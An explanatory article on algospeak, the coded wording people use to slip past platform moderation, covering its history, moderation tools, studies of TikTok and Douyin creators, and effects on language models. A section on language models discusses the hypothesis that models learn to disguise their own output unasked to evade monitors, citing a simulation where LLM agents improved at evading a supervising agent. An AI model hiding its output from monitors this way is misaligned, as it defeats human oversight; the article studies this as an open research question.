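# Coded language under content moderation, and what language models learn from it

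## What coded language is and what it is meant to get past

Coded language is wording that a writer disguises so that the intended readers understand a meaning that other people or machines miss. Writers have long used it to get past censors and police. On social media, they more often use it to get past programs that scan posts before other users see them.

The best-known English case is "unalive". Someone who wants to write that a film character killed himself, but suspects that the platform's software looks for "kill" and "suicide", can write "he unalived himself" instead. A reader who has never met the verb understands it at once from the sentence, since "un-" and "alive" are ordinary English, but a program that compares each word with a list of forbidden ones finds no match. According to Merriam-Webster's slang entry for "unalive", people started using the word to keep their videos and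 comments from being flagged or removed.

*To unalive, or not to unalive* (2024), a post on the language blog Grammarphobia, traces the verb "unalive" to a 2013 episode of the cartoon *Ultimate Spider-Man*. The character Deadpool proposes to "unalive" a villain because he can't say "the k-word" out loud, so the word began as a television joke rather than a way around a social media filter. Grammarphobia found it on the video app TikTok from January 2021. Dictionary.com's *unalive* dates the rise of the suicide sense there to early 2022 and connects it with TikTok's removal of the hashtag #suicide. Both dates can be right if the first marks early uses and the second a surge. The word has since spread beyond social media. The linguist Adam Aleksic told CNN in 2024 that middle-school pupils use it because it makes death easier to talk about, and teachers have told him of essays in which Hamlet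 contemplates "unaliving himself". Anyone who finds "unalive" in a recent text therefore can't tell from the word alone whether its writer was trying to evade moderation.

### What a post has to get past

In content moderation, a platform removes, hides, downranks or demonetises posts under its own rules. In censorship, a state suppresses speech or requires others to suppress it, sometimes through platforms. People use disguised words to get past both. The Chinese versions rely heavily on characters that sound alike and have their own history.

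The simplest moderation tool is a blocklist, which removes, hides or filters any text containing a listed word. It is fast and cheap to run, but it doesn't account for context, so an entry for "kill" catches both a threat and a remark about killing time. It also catches only the strings that someone has added, so "unalive" gets through until a moderator puts it on the list.

A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category, such as hateful or not hateful. Developers usually train it on thousands of posts that people have already labelled. It then gives each new post a score, and the platform acts on posts that score above a threshold it has chosen. Because the classifier uses the whole post, it may still detect a post with a disguised term from the surrounding words. But a term that was missing from the training posts gives it little information.

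Platforms have also begun to moderate with large language models, the general text-predicting systems behind chatbots. A platform can give the model a written rule and a post, and ask whether the post breaks the rule. No one has to list the forbidden words in advance, but the model may not recognise a word that has been disguised.

Human reviewers use context and local knowledge, but there are few of them relative to the number of posts, and they mostly see posts that software or other users have already flagged. A coded post that the software misses may never reach a reviewer.

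Large platforms run these tools together. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company filed with the state's attorney general, describes how automated systems check a post's keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio before it appears. If they find a likely violation, they delete the post when confidence is high and otherwise pass it to a human team. For text, the company uses keyword lists "to find variations of violative text", along with models that interpret context, and says it is starting to use large language models. Staff review flagged posts, user reports, appeals and videos that are gaining many views. They also add new keywords as new kinds of harmful content appear, so a code word works only for a limited time.

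Moderation systems also make mistakes with plainly worded posts. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes one case in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026). TikTok removed a video in which a fact-checker advised viewers on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East, classing the video as violent and criminal behaviour. Full Fact appealed and lost. Mistakes like this give people a reason to disguise their words even when their posts follow the rules.

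### Penalties short of removal

Removal is the penalty a user is most likely to notice, but the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, defines moderation much more broadly. The definition, as reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, covers measures that affect a post's visibility and names "demotion, demonetisation, disabling of access to, or removal thereof".

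Demotion, or downranking, leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. On TikTok the important form is exclusion from the For You feed, a stream of videos that the app selects for each user, where most viewing happens. TikTok makes some material ineligible for that feed even though its rules allow the material on the platform, and it may also make such posts harder to find in search. Demonetisation leaves a video up but stops its maker from earning money from it. For people who make their living from their channels, either penalty can be worse than having one clip deleted. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of algospeak in the journal *American Speech*, describes creators who censor themselves in advance because a collapse in views would threaten their livelihood.

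Some of these penalties are hard to see. Leerssen's *An end to shadow banning?* uses "shadow banning" for moderation sanctions that the people affected cannot detect. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific reason for any restriction on a post's visibility, including demotion. TikTok lets creators look up why a video is ineligible for the feed in an analytics menu, but they have to switch the menu on first. Creators who haven't done so may notice only that their views have dropped, and start guessing which word caused it.

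### Who should understand, and who should not

Algospeak is coded language meant to be understood by people in general and missed by automated moderation. For example, nearly every human reader understands "unalive", but moderation software misses it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) define algospeak formally in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* and write that it "is intended to exclude machines rather than humans". In their account, a person spreading disinformation wants to be widely understood just as a sex educator does, so the label implies nothing about motive.

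A dog whistle sounds innocent to most people but carries a second, usually hostile, meaning for an in-group. For example, neo-Nazis use 88 to mean "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, while most readers see a jersey number or a year of birth. Writers use dog whistles largely for deniability, since they can always claim they meant the innocent reading.

Private group jargon also keeps outsiders from understanding, but it doesn't need to look innocent, and outsiders may notice that they can't follow it. Slang that only a circle of drug dealers understands would be useless as algospeak, because nobody outside the circle would understand a public post written in it.

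In practice, these categories overlap. Hughes and colleagues put algospeak nearer to jargon than Fillies and colleagues do. They compare it to the "anti-languages" that marginalised groups use among themselves, and they credit queer, disabled and Black creators with inventing most of it on TikTok. Their account draws on *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, a 2023 study by Kendra Calhoun and Alexia Fawcett, which likens the effect of algospeak to an "avoidance register", a style of speech used to avoid forbidden words. Erika Marzano, audience manager at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, explains in *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs can get around TikTok's moderation system*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, that her team disguises sensitive words with symbols, numbers and asterisks but avoids substitute words, which can be too specific to one language, culture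 or group. Algospeak on a single platform can therefore range from spellings that anyone can read to terms that a newcomer needs explained. It is also no longer confined to English. *A New Semantic Artifact Based Framework for Studying and Documenting Algospeak* (Khan, Gugliotta and colleagues, 2026) discusses its use in Italian and Arabic.

### How writers disguise a word

Respelling keeps the word but changes its letters. A well-known example is "le$bean" for "lesbian", which people began to pronounce as "le dollar bean". Adding spaces also disguises a word, as in "sm o ke", one of the disguises that *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) lists in a survey of users. A filter that looks for exact matches misses these spellings, but a program that turns symbols back into letters and removes the spaces can undo many of them.

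Homophone substitution, in the strict sense, replaces a word or character with another that sounds the same or nearly the same. A reader can recognize "seggs" as "sex" by saying it aloud. Looser sound-alikes share only a beginning or a rhythm with the original word, such as "panini" for "pandemic".

Coded language can replace a written word with an emoji. The ear of corn emoji, for example, stands for pornography because "corn" rhymes with "porn."

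Repurposed words are harder to block with a blocklist. "Accountant" means "sex worker" in some TikTok videos, and a platform that blocked the word would also block posts by actual accountants. But readers who don't already know the coded meaning can't work it out from the word. Publicity can also make a repurposed word less useful. Hughes and colleagues give the example of "camping", a term for travelling to another state for an abortion, which spread after the US Supreme Court ended federal protection for abortion in 2022. Once news reports had explained it, the people it was supposed to hide the subject from could understand it too.

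Paraphrase replaces the word with a description, such as "the opposite of love" for "hate". Each word in the description is harmless on its own, and only the combination conveys the meaning.

Writers combine these methods and also use them in speech, saying the substitute aloud in case the software checks audio. Some substitutes don't fit neatly into any of these groups. For example, "blink in lio" mixes up the first sounds of "link in bio", the phrase creators use to direct viewers to a web address on their profile.

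### Forerunners and the name

None of these tricks is new. Russian authors under the tsars wrote in what the satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin called Aesopian language, after the Greek teller of fables. They put political criticism into allegory and hints that practised readers would understand but that might still get past a censor. When sex between men was a crime in Britain, gay men used a vocabulary called Polari to hide their conversations from bystanders and to recognise one another.

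Leetspeak, which writes "leet" (from "elite") as "1337", began in early online culture. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) repeats a hypothesis that hackers used it to make their material inaccessible, while other accounts describe it as an in-joke among bulletin board users and gamers at the expense of newcomers. People later used its number-for-letter spellings to get past moderation software.

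In 2018 the internet researcher Emily van der Nagel described "Voldemorting", which is writing about a person or topic without using the usual name. The term comes from the Harry Potter villain whom other characters refuse to name. Users Voldemort to deny the subject attention, or to keep a post out of searches and away from unwelcome readers. By 2018 users were already choosing words based on how software would sort them.

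The term "algospeak", from "algorithm" and "speak", appeared around 2021 and became widely known in April 2022, when Taylor Lorenz wrote about it in *The Washington Post*. Aleksic's book *Algospeak* (2025) extends the term to any language change caused mainly by digital platforms, including slang that spreads because recommendation systems reward it. In a review, the linguist Brett Cumming objected that such a broad definition may include changes with ordinary social causes. The older, narrower sense is more useful for questions about evasion, since much of the slang in the broader category never had a filter to get past.

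### How language models learn, and how researchers score them

Language models are also trained on public posts, including those with disguised words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers gather a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers don't supply definitions, but if "unalived" keeps appearing where "killed" would fit, the model comes to treat the two words alike.

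Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including what it refuses. Developers typically train the model to imitate examples of good replies. They then have it produce its own replies, score them by human preference, another model or an automatic check, and adjust the model towards the higher scores. A model might learn three easily confused things from coded text: knowledge of what a code means, the ability to make new codes, and a disposition to use codes unasked in order to avoid detection. For example, a model could explain "unalive" perfectly without ever using such a word to hide something.

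Researchers often compare models using a static benchmark, a fixed set of test items written at one time and reused for each model. One might consist of a thousand posts that people have labelled hateful or harmless. Because every model is tested on the same posts, a difference in score reflects a difference between the models. But the posts keep the vocabulary of the year they were collected, so they don't reflect later vocabulary drift, the change over time in which words people use and what those words mean.

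The usual score for such a test is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged items that deserved flagging, with recall, the share of deserving items that the system flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of a thousand posts are hateful, and a classifier flags 80 posts, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is about 0.67. If the writers then disguise their words so that the classifier misses 30 of those 60 hateful posts but still flags the same 20 harmless ones, precision falls to 0.60, recall to 0.30 and F1 to 0.40. Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, falls only from 94 to 91 per cent, because most of the posts are harmless.

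## The main views and where they disagree

Researchers and commentators disagree about why people write in code, how the resulting text affects language models, and whether older safety tests can still detect it.

### Why people write in code

On one account, coded language is a product of suppression. A platform blocks a word, users find a replacement, the platform blocks that too, and users move on again, so the blocklist is always out of date. Fillies and colleagues call this cycle a "continuous spiral". Reason's *Algorithmic censorship changes the way we talk* (2025) interprets the same pattern optimistically, as a sign that censorship is failing, since neither bans nor subtle incentives stop people from talking about what they care about.

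*Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026) makes the most detailed case that moderators' word lists lag behind coded language. Peter Benzoni, who works at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, an extremism research organisation, follows antisemitic vocabulary that starts on 4chan, an anonymous forum with few limits on what users post. Users there constantly coin new terms, most of which die out. Regulars who also post on X, formerly Twitter, bring a few with them. People on X pick these terms up without the original context, and repetition makes them ordinary. Compounds that contain an open slur rarely spread to X, because nobody can pass them off as innocent.

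"Goyslop" combines "goy", Hebrew and Yiddish for a non-Jew, with "slop". The word began with a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites spread unhealthy food to weaken everyone else. Health and wellness creators now use it for processed food in general, and many people who repeat it have little idea where it came from. Benzoni argues that by the time a platform flags the word, the next one is already spreading.

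He expects software that compares meanings to fail as well. Such software turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A post about "goyslop" gets numbers close to those of ordinary complaints about junk food, so the software is no better able to spot it than a human reader is. He proposes that platforms track how words move from fringe forums to large sites, and treat a sudden spike in an old forum term as an early warning.

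This supports the claim that lists trail new terms more strongly than the claim that suppression creates them. The terms Benzoni follows begin on a forum where moderators suppress very little. Moderation and ordinary disapproval seem to matter later, by favouring terms that look harmless.

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026), a study of captions on Chinese film-summary videos, argues that what users believe about moderation matters more than what platforms actually moderate. Users can't see how the software works, so they guess what is restricted from falling view counts, stories about other people's penalties and lists of supposedly sensitive words. They disguise anything that might be risky. Others copy them, audiences learn the code, and eventually a whole community treats the plain word as off limits. In Zhao's view, algospeak therefore both evades restrictions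 and strengthens them.

Reassurance from a platform doesn't help much if users distrust the platform. A vice president of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has said it is a rumour that users need to write *mi* ("rice") instead of "money", and that people believe the circulating word lists without question. In BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), YouTube and Meta said they have no list of banned or restricted words, and TikTok called the idea a misconception. TikTok's filing in California describes keyword lists, so its denial is true only in a narrow sense, because a listed word may trigger a check without TikTok banning it in every context. BBC News also found past cases in which platforms quietly restricted particular users or subjects, so the distrust has some basis.

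The same report gives an example of how belief in censorship can spread without an actual rule against the topic. In August 2025, during protests against immigration raids, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" in Los Angeles because they thought platforms were hiding news of the demonstrations. The linguist Adam Aleksic said there was no evidence of such suppression and that people were "hypercorrecting". But viewers enjoyed being in on the joke, the "festival" videos did better than plainly worded ones, and users took that success as proof of censorship.

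The two accounts are compatible. In WILL's *From cool to selfie to slay*, a broadcast interview, Aleksic says that TikTok suppresses videos that use "kill", although he doubts that it suppresses another subject. Real penalties for some words could easily make people nervous about others. The accounts disagree about what would happen if a platform dropped a rule and users could safely write the plain word again. The plain word should come back if suppression drives the coding, but people should keep using the coded word if belief and habit drive it. The New Inquiry's *Tiktok LLM* gives some reason to expect the coded word to persist, since it found "seggs" in a tweet and "unaliving spree" in the publicity for a book, where TikTok's filters have no effect.

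### What coded text does to language models

The most worrying possibility is that text full of coded language teaches models to disguise things themselves, though this is best treated as a hypothesis. The nearest published warning is about explanations of codes. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), which classifies coded posts from TikTok and the social network Bluesky, warns that detailed explanations help people build detectors but may also make evasion easier to reproduce or extend.

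For the hypothesis to hold, several things have to happen. Many coded posts have to reach the pretraining data, perhaps because a filter that removes "kill" misses "unalive". The model has to learn what the codes mean, and then learn general methods, such as substituting a sound-alike, that it can apply to words it has never seen disguised. It also has to learn when people use coded language. Posters often explain why they use it, for example by saying that a video would be taken down if they used the real word, so the text links disguise with being watched. Finally, a model working under a monitor would have to apply that link to its own output without being asked, and keep doing so after post-training.

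The early steps give a model knowledge and ability, and only the last step gives it a disposition. *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (2024) is evidence about ability. In that simulation, agents run by language models became better at getting past a supervising agent while still conveying their information accurately. But the researchers built the simulation to study evasion, so it doesn't show that a model would evade a monitor unasked. It also doesn't show that the models learned the skill from coded posts.

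Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, give a reason to expect the opposite effect. Developers usually filter toxic text out of pretraining data, and these researchers argue for keeping some of it. Their argument is geometric. A model represents a concept, roughly, as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

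E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is an arrow of length one pointing in the concept's direction. An entanglement of 0 means the arrow is at right angles to all the others, and a value near 1 means it lies almost along the same line as another. A concept that rarely appears in the training data tends to end up entangled. If toxicity is rare in the data, pushing the model away from it therefore tends to disturb unrelated abilities too. Adding toxic examples, up to a point, gives the concept a cleaner direction, which the developer can detect and suppress with less damage. Li and colleagues add that, according to earlier research, post-training only bypasses the machinery that produces toxic text. If that machinery stays in the model, developers are better off being able to find it.

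The researchers worked with openly toxic posts from 4chan, so applying their argument to coded language requires further assumptions. A model would have to connect "seggs" with sex, which seems likely if it has read the word often enough. Developers would also have to find a direction for disguise itself. The researchers found the direction for toxicity using thousands of texts that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. Labels for disguise are harder to get, because people labelling the texts will miss the well-disguised ones.

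This argument and the worry about learned evasion can both be right. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a model pretrained on toxic data was more toxic than one pretrained without it, but less toxic once both had been steered away from toxicity. Coded text might likewise increase a model's tendency to disguise things while making that tendency easier to remove. If so, the model's behavior after post-training is what matters, because that is the version the public uses.

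The blogger Anil Dash (2026) is more concerned about the words people stop using. In his essay *We are going to kill "unalive"*, he argues that a generation has grown up letting platforms choose its vocabulary, and that people who can't say a thing plainly will find it harder to think about. AI companies then train their products on the resulting text. He reasons that if nobody can write "genocide" on the major platforms, models trained on those platforms will learn little about genocide.

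Dash also points out that coded language can hurt readers, because someone who filters out posts about rape will still see the ones that say "grape". He wants people to write what they mean, though he doesn't object to content warnings or to abbreviations such as "SA" for sexual assault. He also wants them to publish in places they control, such as blogs and newsletters, and to protest loudly if a platform limits them. He grants that some will discover they were obeying limits that never existed, which brings him close to Zhao's view.

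The genocide example goes too far, since developers also train models on news, books and reference works that use the word freely. The argument is more plausible for things that people mostly describe on social media, such as their own experience of abuse. Models have less to learn from when people drop a subject than when they disguise it, since a model that has learned what "grape" stands for can still learn from a post that uses it. Zhao found hardly any disguised political terms in the captions and suspects that creators avoid those subjects altogether.

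### Whether old safety tests still work

Developers often include hate speech benchmarks in their safety evaluations. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hatevolution* that these benchmarks may make models look safer than they are, because their vocabulary stays fixed while language changes. The British word "gammon", for instance, once meant only a kind of ham but later also became a political insult. A test written before that change contains no insulting uses of the word, so a model that doesn't recognize the insult scores no worse. Words can also become less hostile, as when people reclaim a slur used against them, and a model that follows the old labels will then flag harmless posts. The researchers want developers to use tests that account for changes in language over time.

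The best reply is that much of the old vocabulary stays in use. In a 2024 interview published by the University of Illinois, a researcher says that some coded words are popular only briefly but others last, such as "unalive" and "accountant", which is older than TikTok. Benzoni's own data give the reply some support, since the most common antisemitism he found was casual abuse, much of it in familiar slurs. But his team found posts by searching for about 1,000 keywords, so it would have missed posts whose only hostile words were too new to be on the list.

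Both sides can accept that an old test still measures how well a model handles old words, but they disagree about how much of today's hate speech uses those words. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of hateful posts in the old vocabulary and 40 per cent of those in the new. If a tenth of hateful posts use new terms, it catches 85 per cent overall, so the old test's figure of 90 is only slightly too high. If half do, it catches 65 per cent, but the old test's figure is still 90.

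### The questions of fact

These positions divide on eight questions that evidence could settle:

1. Do people mainly disguise words that platforms really penalise, or words that they only think platforms penalise?
2. Does Chinese state censorship lead to the same kind of coding as commercial moderation, or does it more often lead to silence?
3. How heavily can writers disguise a message before they lose their readers? Fillies and colleagues hold that there is a measurable limit. The comedian Alex Pearlman, who began calling the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man", told BBC News that a large part of an audience won't know whom such a code refers to.
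4. Can language models read coded language? *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of Chinese-language reviews on Google Maps, found that even strong models often fail to notice it. Zhao, on the other hand, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and decode disguised captions, though only with a manual check of its answers.
5. After platforms have moderated posts and developers have filtered their data, how much plain wording is left for a model to learn from, and how much disguised wording?
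6. Do models that know the codes start using them unasked to avoid detection, and does post-training stop them?
7. How much does hateful vocabulary change from year to year, and does the change alter which models look safest?
8. Can detection software catch a new term before it has spread widely? Benzoni doubts it, while Douyin's officials say their systems can recognise sensitive words even after users have altered them. A detector that good would also expose the vulnerable people who, as *Beyond Surface Forms* notes, use coded language to protect themselves.

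## Whether real rules or believed rules drive the coding

Two kinds of study could show that moderation makes people disguise words. A researcher could find a platform that changed a rule on a known date and check whether users changed their wording afterwards. Instagram is a good case of such a change. A researcher could also post the same video many times, half the time with "suicide" and half with "unalive", and compare how many people the platform shows each version to. This would show whether users gain anything by disguising the word. Recent audits of TikTok compare topics or political sides, so they provide little evidence of how a single word affects a video's reach.

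### Instagram's hashtag bans

In February 2012 a Huffington Post writer published an exposé of "thinspiration" blogs, which present extreme thinness as a goal. By May, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr had announced plans to limit material that promotes eating disorders. Instagram stopped returning results for searches on some hashtags, including #proana (short for "pro-anorexia"), and attached warnings to others.

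Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, studied what happened next, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, a period that starts before the ban and ends well after it. Users respelled the restricted tags. The paper's title is a respelling of "thigh gap", and another example is #proanaa, with an extra "a". These spellings got around the ban because it applied to particular strings of letters, and anyone who knew a new spelling could still search for it. Zhao, summarising the study, writes that the communities that used these spellings grew even stronger.

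This is the best evidence that a real rule can produce coded spelling. The ban was public, users could confirm it by typing the tag into the search box, and the new words were versions of the banned ones. The evidence that the ban strengthened the communities is weaker, because Instagram itself was growing quickly in those years.

Users also moved beyond respelling. By 2018, they were leaving out hashtags and other written clues altogether, according to *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018). A researcher who counted only respelled tags at that point would have seen a decline and might have concluded that people no longer felt a need to hide.

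### Words that TikTok has filtered

Users can rarely check today's penalties as easily as they could check a banned hashtag. In March 2022, journalists at the German public broadcasters NDR and WDR and the news programme *Tagesschau* tried to find TikTok's filters by posting 100 words and phrases from different accounts. Table.Media's *TikTok filters content in Germany* (2022) reports that 19 of the terms failed to appear in at least three attempts.

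According to DW's *TikTok censoring LGBTQ, Nazi terms in Germany* (2022), the blocked words included "porn" and "sex", but also "gay", "queer", "LGBTQ" and the name of the Chinese tennis player Peng Shuai. Users could post the words, but nobody else could see the posts. Basic Tutorials' *TikTok uses word filters in Germany to suppress certain comments* reports that TikTok admitted mistakes and confirmed that it filtered some material automatically. TikTok then unblocked some of the words.

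So at least one platform has hidden posts because of individual harmless words. The companies told BBC News in 2025 that they suppress posts only for breaking published rules and always notify the user. The German test doesn't fit that account of TikTok, although it covered only one country, three years earlier. It also makes more plausible Aleksic's claim, repeated in Reuters' *Algospeak*, that TikTok suppresses the word "kill". But BBC News reasonably objects that if TikTok wanted to limit videos about murder, it would presumably have suppressed "unalive" by now too.

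Other known cases of suppression have less to do with vocabulary. In 2019 Reuter and Köver published excerpts from TikTok's internal rules on the German news site Netzpolitik. The rules allowed the company to limit the reach of protest videos. Leaked documents from the same year contained instructions for moderators to hold back videos by users they considered ugly, poor or disabled. TikTok called this a blunt measure against bullying that it had since dropped. A different spelling wouldn't have helped users whose videos were held back because of their appearance. These cases give users good reason to distrust the platform, but they don't explain why users change their words in response.

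Meta allows a better test because it openly reduced the reach of political posts from 2023 until 2025 and then reversed the policy. If real rules drive the coding, disguised political words on Instagram should have become less common after the policy ended.

### What creators report

In June and July 2022, researchers from Gordon College, Washington and Lee University and Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 19 TikTok creators about algospeak. The researchers had searched the app for 70 known coded terms and written to 198 people who used one. Most of the 19 creators were American, and their accounts had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. Their topics included sex education, race, books, pole dancing and daily life.

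Many creators had worked out their own list of dangerous words by trial and error. TikTok removed a video by one creator, who teaches about sexual assault, and classed it as harassment because its text included the word "harassment". Videos with the word partly masked stayed up. Another creator said TikTok restricted ten uploads of a video containing the words "gay" and "trans", then distributed the eleventh, which used a lot of algospeak.

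Creators can see that these videos disappeared, but it is much harder for them to know why. The eleventh upload might have succeeded because of the new wording, or because a different reviewer looked at it. Nobody tested this by posting plain and coded versions in random order. The researchers also recruited people through their use of coded terms, so they heard little from creators who speak plainly and do well. One interviewee who talked openly about abortion rights was surprised that others thought they had to disguise the word.

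The researchers' own searches provide firmer evidence. When they searched TikTok for "sewer slide" ("suicide"), "kermit sewer slide" ("commit suicide") and "ouid" ("weed"), the app displayed a reminder of its rules or a crisis line instead of videos. So by mid-2022, TikTok's search function already recognised some of the codes.

Several interviewees had noticed the platform getting better at detecting coded words. They said it easily recognised "s3x", so people moved on to "seggs", which some expected to fail too. They turned to emoji, whispering and gestures. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) documents the same mixture of text, speech and image in more recent TikTok videos.

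In a larger survey, *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, Eddie Ungless and colleagues questioned 627 British users and found that marginalised users often felt censored for posts within the rules. But the researchers had told respondents that a video with very few views might be a sign of suppression, so some of the reported suppression may have been ordinary unpopularity. The survey is therefore better evidence of what users believe than of what TikTok did.

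### Disguised captions on Chinese film summaries

Zhao studied what creators wrote in 200,913 film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels, each with at least 1,000 videos. In these videos, a narrator retells the plot over clips, with captions fixed into the picture. The plots often involve murders and police officers, and creators often say a word plainly while disguising it in the caption. Of the 96 channels, 73 also appeared on Douyin, usually with a much larger following there, so Zhao assumes that Douyin's moderation matters most to them.

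Software extracted the captions from the video frames. Zhao looked for one type of disguise, in which a writer replaces a Chinese character with letters from its pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in the Latin alphabet. The word for "police", *jingcha*, has two characters, and a creator might write the first as "j" and leave the second unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-4o, after extra training on examples, suggested disguised words and their plain equivalents. Zhao checked every suggestion and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 disguised terms. The method leaves out emoji, substitute words and skipped words, so the true amount of coding is higher.

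About 80 per cent of the channels disguised words at least sometimes, but only 15 per cent of the videos contained a disguised word. Zhao also calculated how often creators disguised the words in the dictionary:

alteration rate = disguised uses / (disguised uses + plain uses)

Creators disguised words about killing most often, at a rate of 5.5 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for poison and drugs, 3.5 per cent for weapons and 1.1 per cent for money. Zhao's counts for all the topics give an overall rate of about 2.7 per cent, so creators wrote the plain word roughly 36 times for every time they disguised it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a whole community now treats the plain words as off limits. Most channels disguise a few words, and a minority disguise a lot.

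To find out what worried the creators, Zhao used two commercial programs, Cizhua and Check51, that creators run on their scripts before posting. Zhao put the plain words back into a 5 per cent sample of the captions and recorded what the programs flagged. The programs were a poor guide to which words creators hide. They flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had disguised (36 per cent), and gave thousands of warnings about words that creators had left alone. Zhao acknowledges that companies selling such programs have a reason to warn too often, because customers notice a missed word more than a needless warning.

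The reasons Cizhua and Check51 gave for flagging terms are more informative. Cizhua most often flagged uncivilised or violent language. Check51 most often warned that a term might break China's advertising law or had appeared in known penalty cases. That law forbids sellers to make absolute claims such as "the best", and the authorities have penalised many online merchants under it. Film narrators also disguise "first" and "most", even in a line about a character's most beloved father, which is not advertising. Douyin's vice president has said that the restriction applies only to e-commerce. These creators are therefore responding to a real rule but applying it far more widely than Douyin says it applies.

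Zhao expected creators to be more careful when a sponsor was paying them. Only 498 videos contained an advertisement read out by the narrator, but they pointed the other way. In a statistical model of 142,036 videos that took account of caption length and the channel's popularity, a video with an advertisement had an alteration rate 1.26 percentage points lower. For the 189 most frequently disguised words, the rate was 3.11 points lower. A comparison with videos that the same channels posted on the same days shows where the difference lies:

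| Topic | Disguised in videos with an advertisement (%) | Disguised in same-day videos without one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Weapons | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Poison and drugs | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Police | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Blood | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The increase for "most" and "first" makes sense if creators respond to real rules, since the advertising law matters more in a video that contains an advertisement. But the increase is less than one percentage point and comes from a small group of videos. Zhao has no explanation for the drop in other topics. Sponsors may prefer captions that are easy to read, though the study has no information on sponsors' preferences. Zhao also found no change in a channel's habits after its first advertisement.

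Zhao attributes the coding that remains to a "trust gap", in which creators accept Douyin's official warnings but don't believe its assurances that other words are safe. This is plausible, but Zhao measured neither trust nor penalties. A creator who had lost viewers on Douyin for writing "kill" would produce the same captions as one who had only heard a rumour. We can tell from the data that creators' habits don't match Douyin's stated rules, but not whether they match what Douyin does in practice.

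### Audits of reach

Outsiders usually look for hidden penalties by comparing view counts. In 2022 the advocacy group Accelerate Change announced the results of an experiment with non-partisan videos encouraging Americans to vote. Its president said TikTok was suppressing more than 65 per cent of the views on such videos (Tubefilter, 2022). A hidden penalty could produce a gap like that, but so could viewers scrolling past reminders to vote.

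*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) shows how easily view counts mislead. The study followed 67 accounts on opposing sides of three subjects: US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. For most of April 2026, it recorded the views on 2,753 videos every hour, for a total of 556,946 readings.

Ibrahim and Girmay found no difference in reach between the two sides when they reduced each account to a single figure, based on its videos' peak views per thousand followers. In an earlier analysis, they had treated every reading of a video's view count as separate evidence. One side then seemed to be losing reach, and the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But a video's view count at three o'clock is nearly the same as its count at two, and each account supplied more than 8,000 readings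 on average. The apparent suppression came from this repeated counting and from differences in the accounts' size and language.

Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that TikTok wasn't suppressing either side to a moderate or large degree, though they had too few immigration videos to judge that subject. This is good evidence against one popular belief, but it doesn't settle whether TikTok penalises particular words. If TikTok demoted every video containing "kill", both sides could lose viewers equally and the comparison would show no difference. They don't claim to detect penalties on individual posts.

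Ibrahim and Girmay's result shows why creators' own evidence is so unreliable. They cite a representative US survey in which a drop in engagement was the most common sign people used to diagnose their own shadow bans, mentioned by 44 per cent. A creator who compares this week's views with last week's faces the same problem of interpretation that Ibrahim and Girmay did, with much less data.

Coincidences can also lead users to suspect suppression. On 22 January 2026 TikTok announced that American investors would take majority ownership of its US business, and a server outage followed three days later. Many users reported that the app was suppressing political videos. In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover*, Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven co-authors found that posts on all the topics they examined fell almost to zero around the outage, and views then began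 to recover. A technical failure explains that pattern better than political censorship. But the researchers couldn't rule out a small number of hidden penalties or a change to the recommendation system, and they had no access to private messages, where users said TikTok was blocking the word "Epstein".

Even a sound audit may not stay accurate for long. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results were hard to reproduce and soon out of date. The German word test therefore can't establish what TikTok filters now, and a reassuring result from April 2026 can't show that creators were wrong in 2022.

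The paired-post experiment would get closer to an answer, but viewers' tastes could skew its results. People who called the Los Angeles protests a "music festival" gained viewers because audiences enjoyed the joke. If an "unalive" video does better than its "suicide" twin, viewers may have preferred it for similar reasons. The German journalists avoided this problem by checking whether a post appeared at all, which doesn't depend on anyone liking it. A modern version of their test, with plain and coded spellings posted in random order, would be inexpensive and useful to creators.

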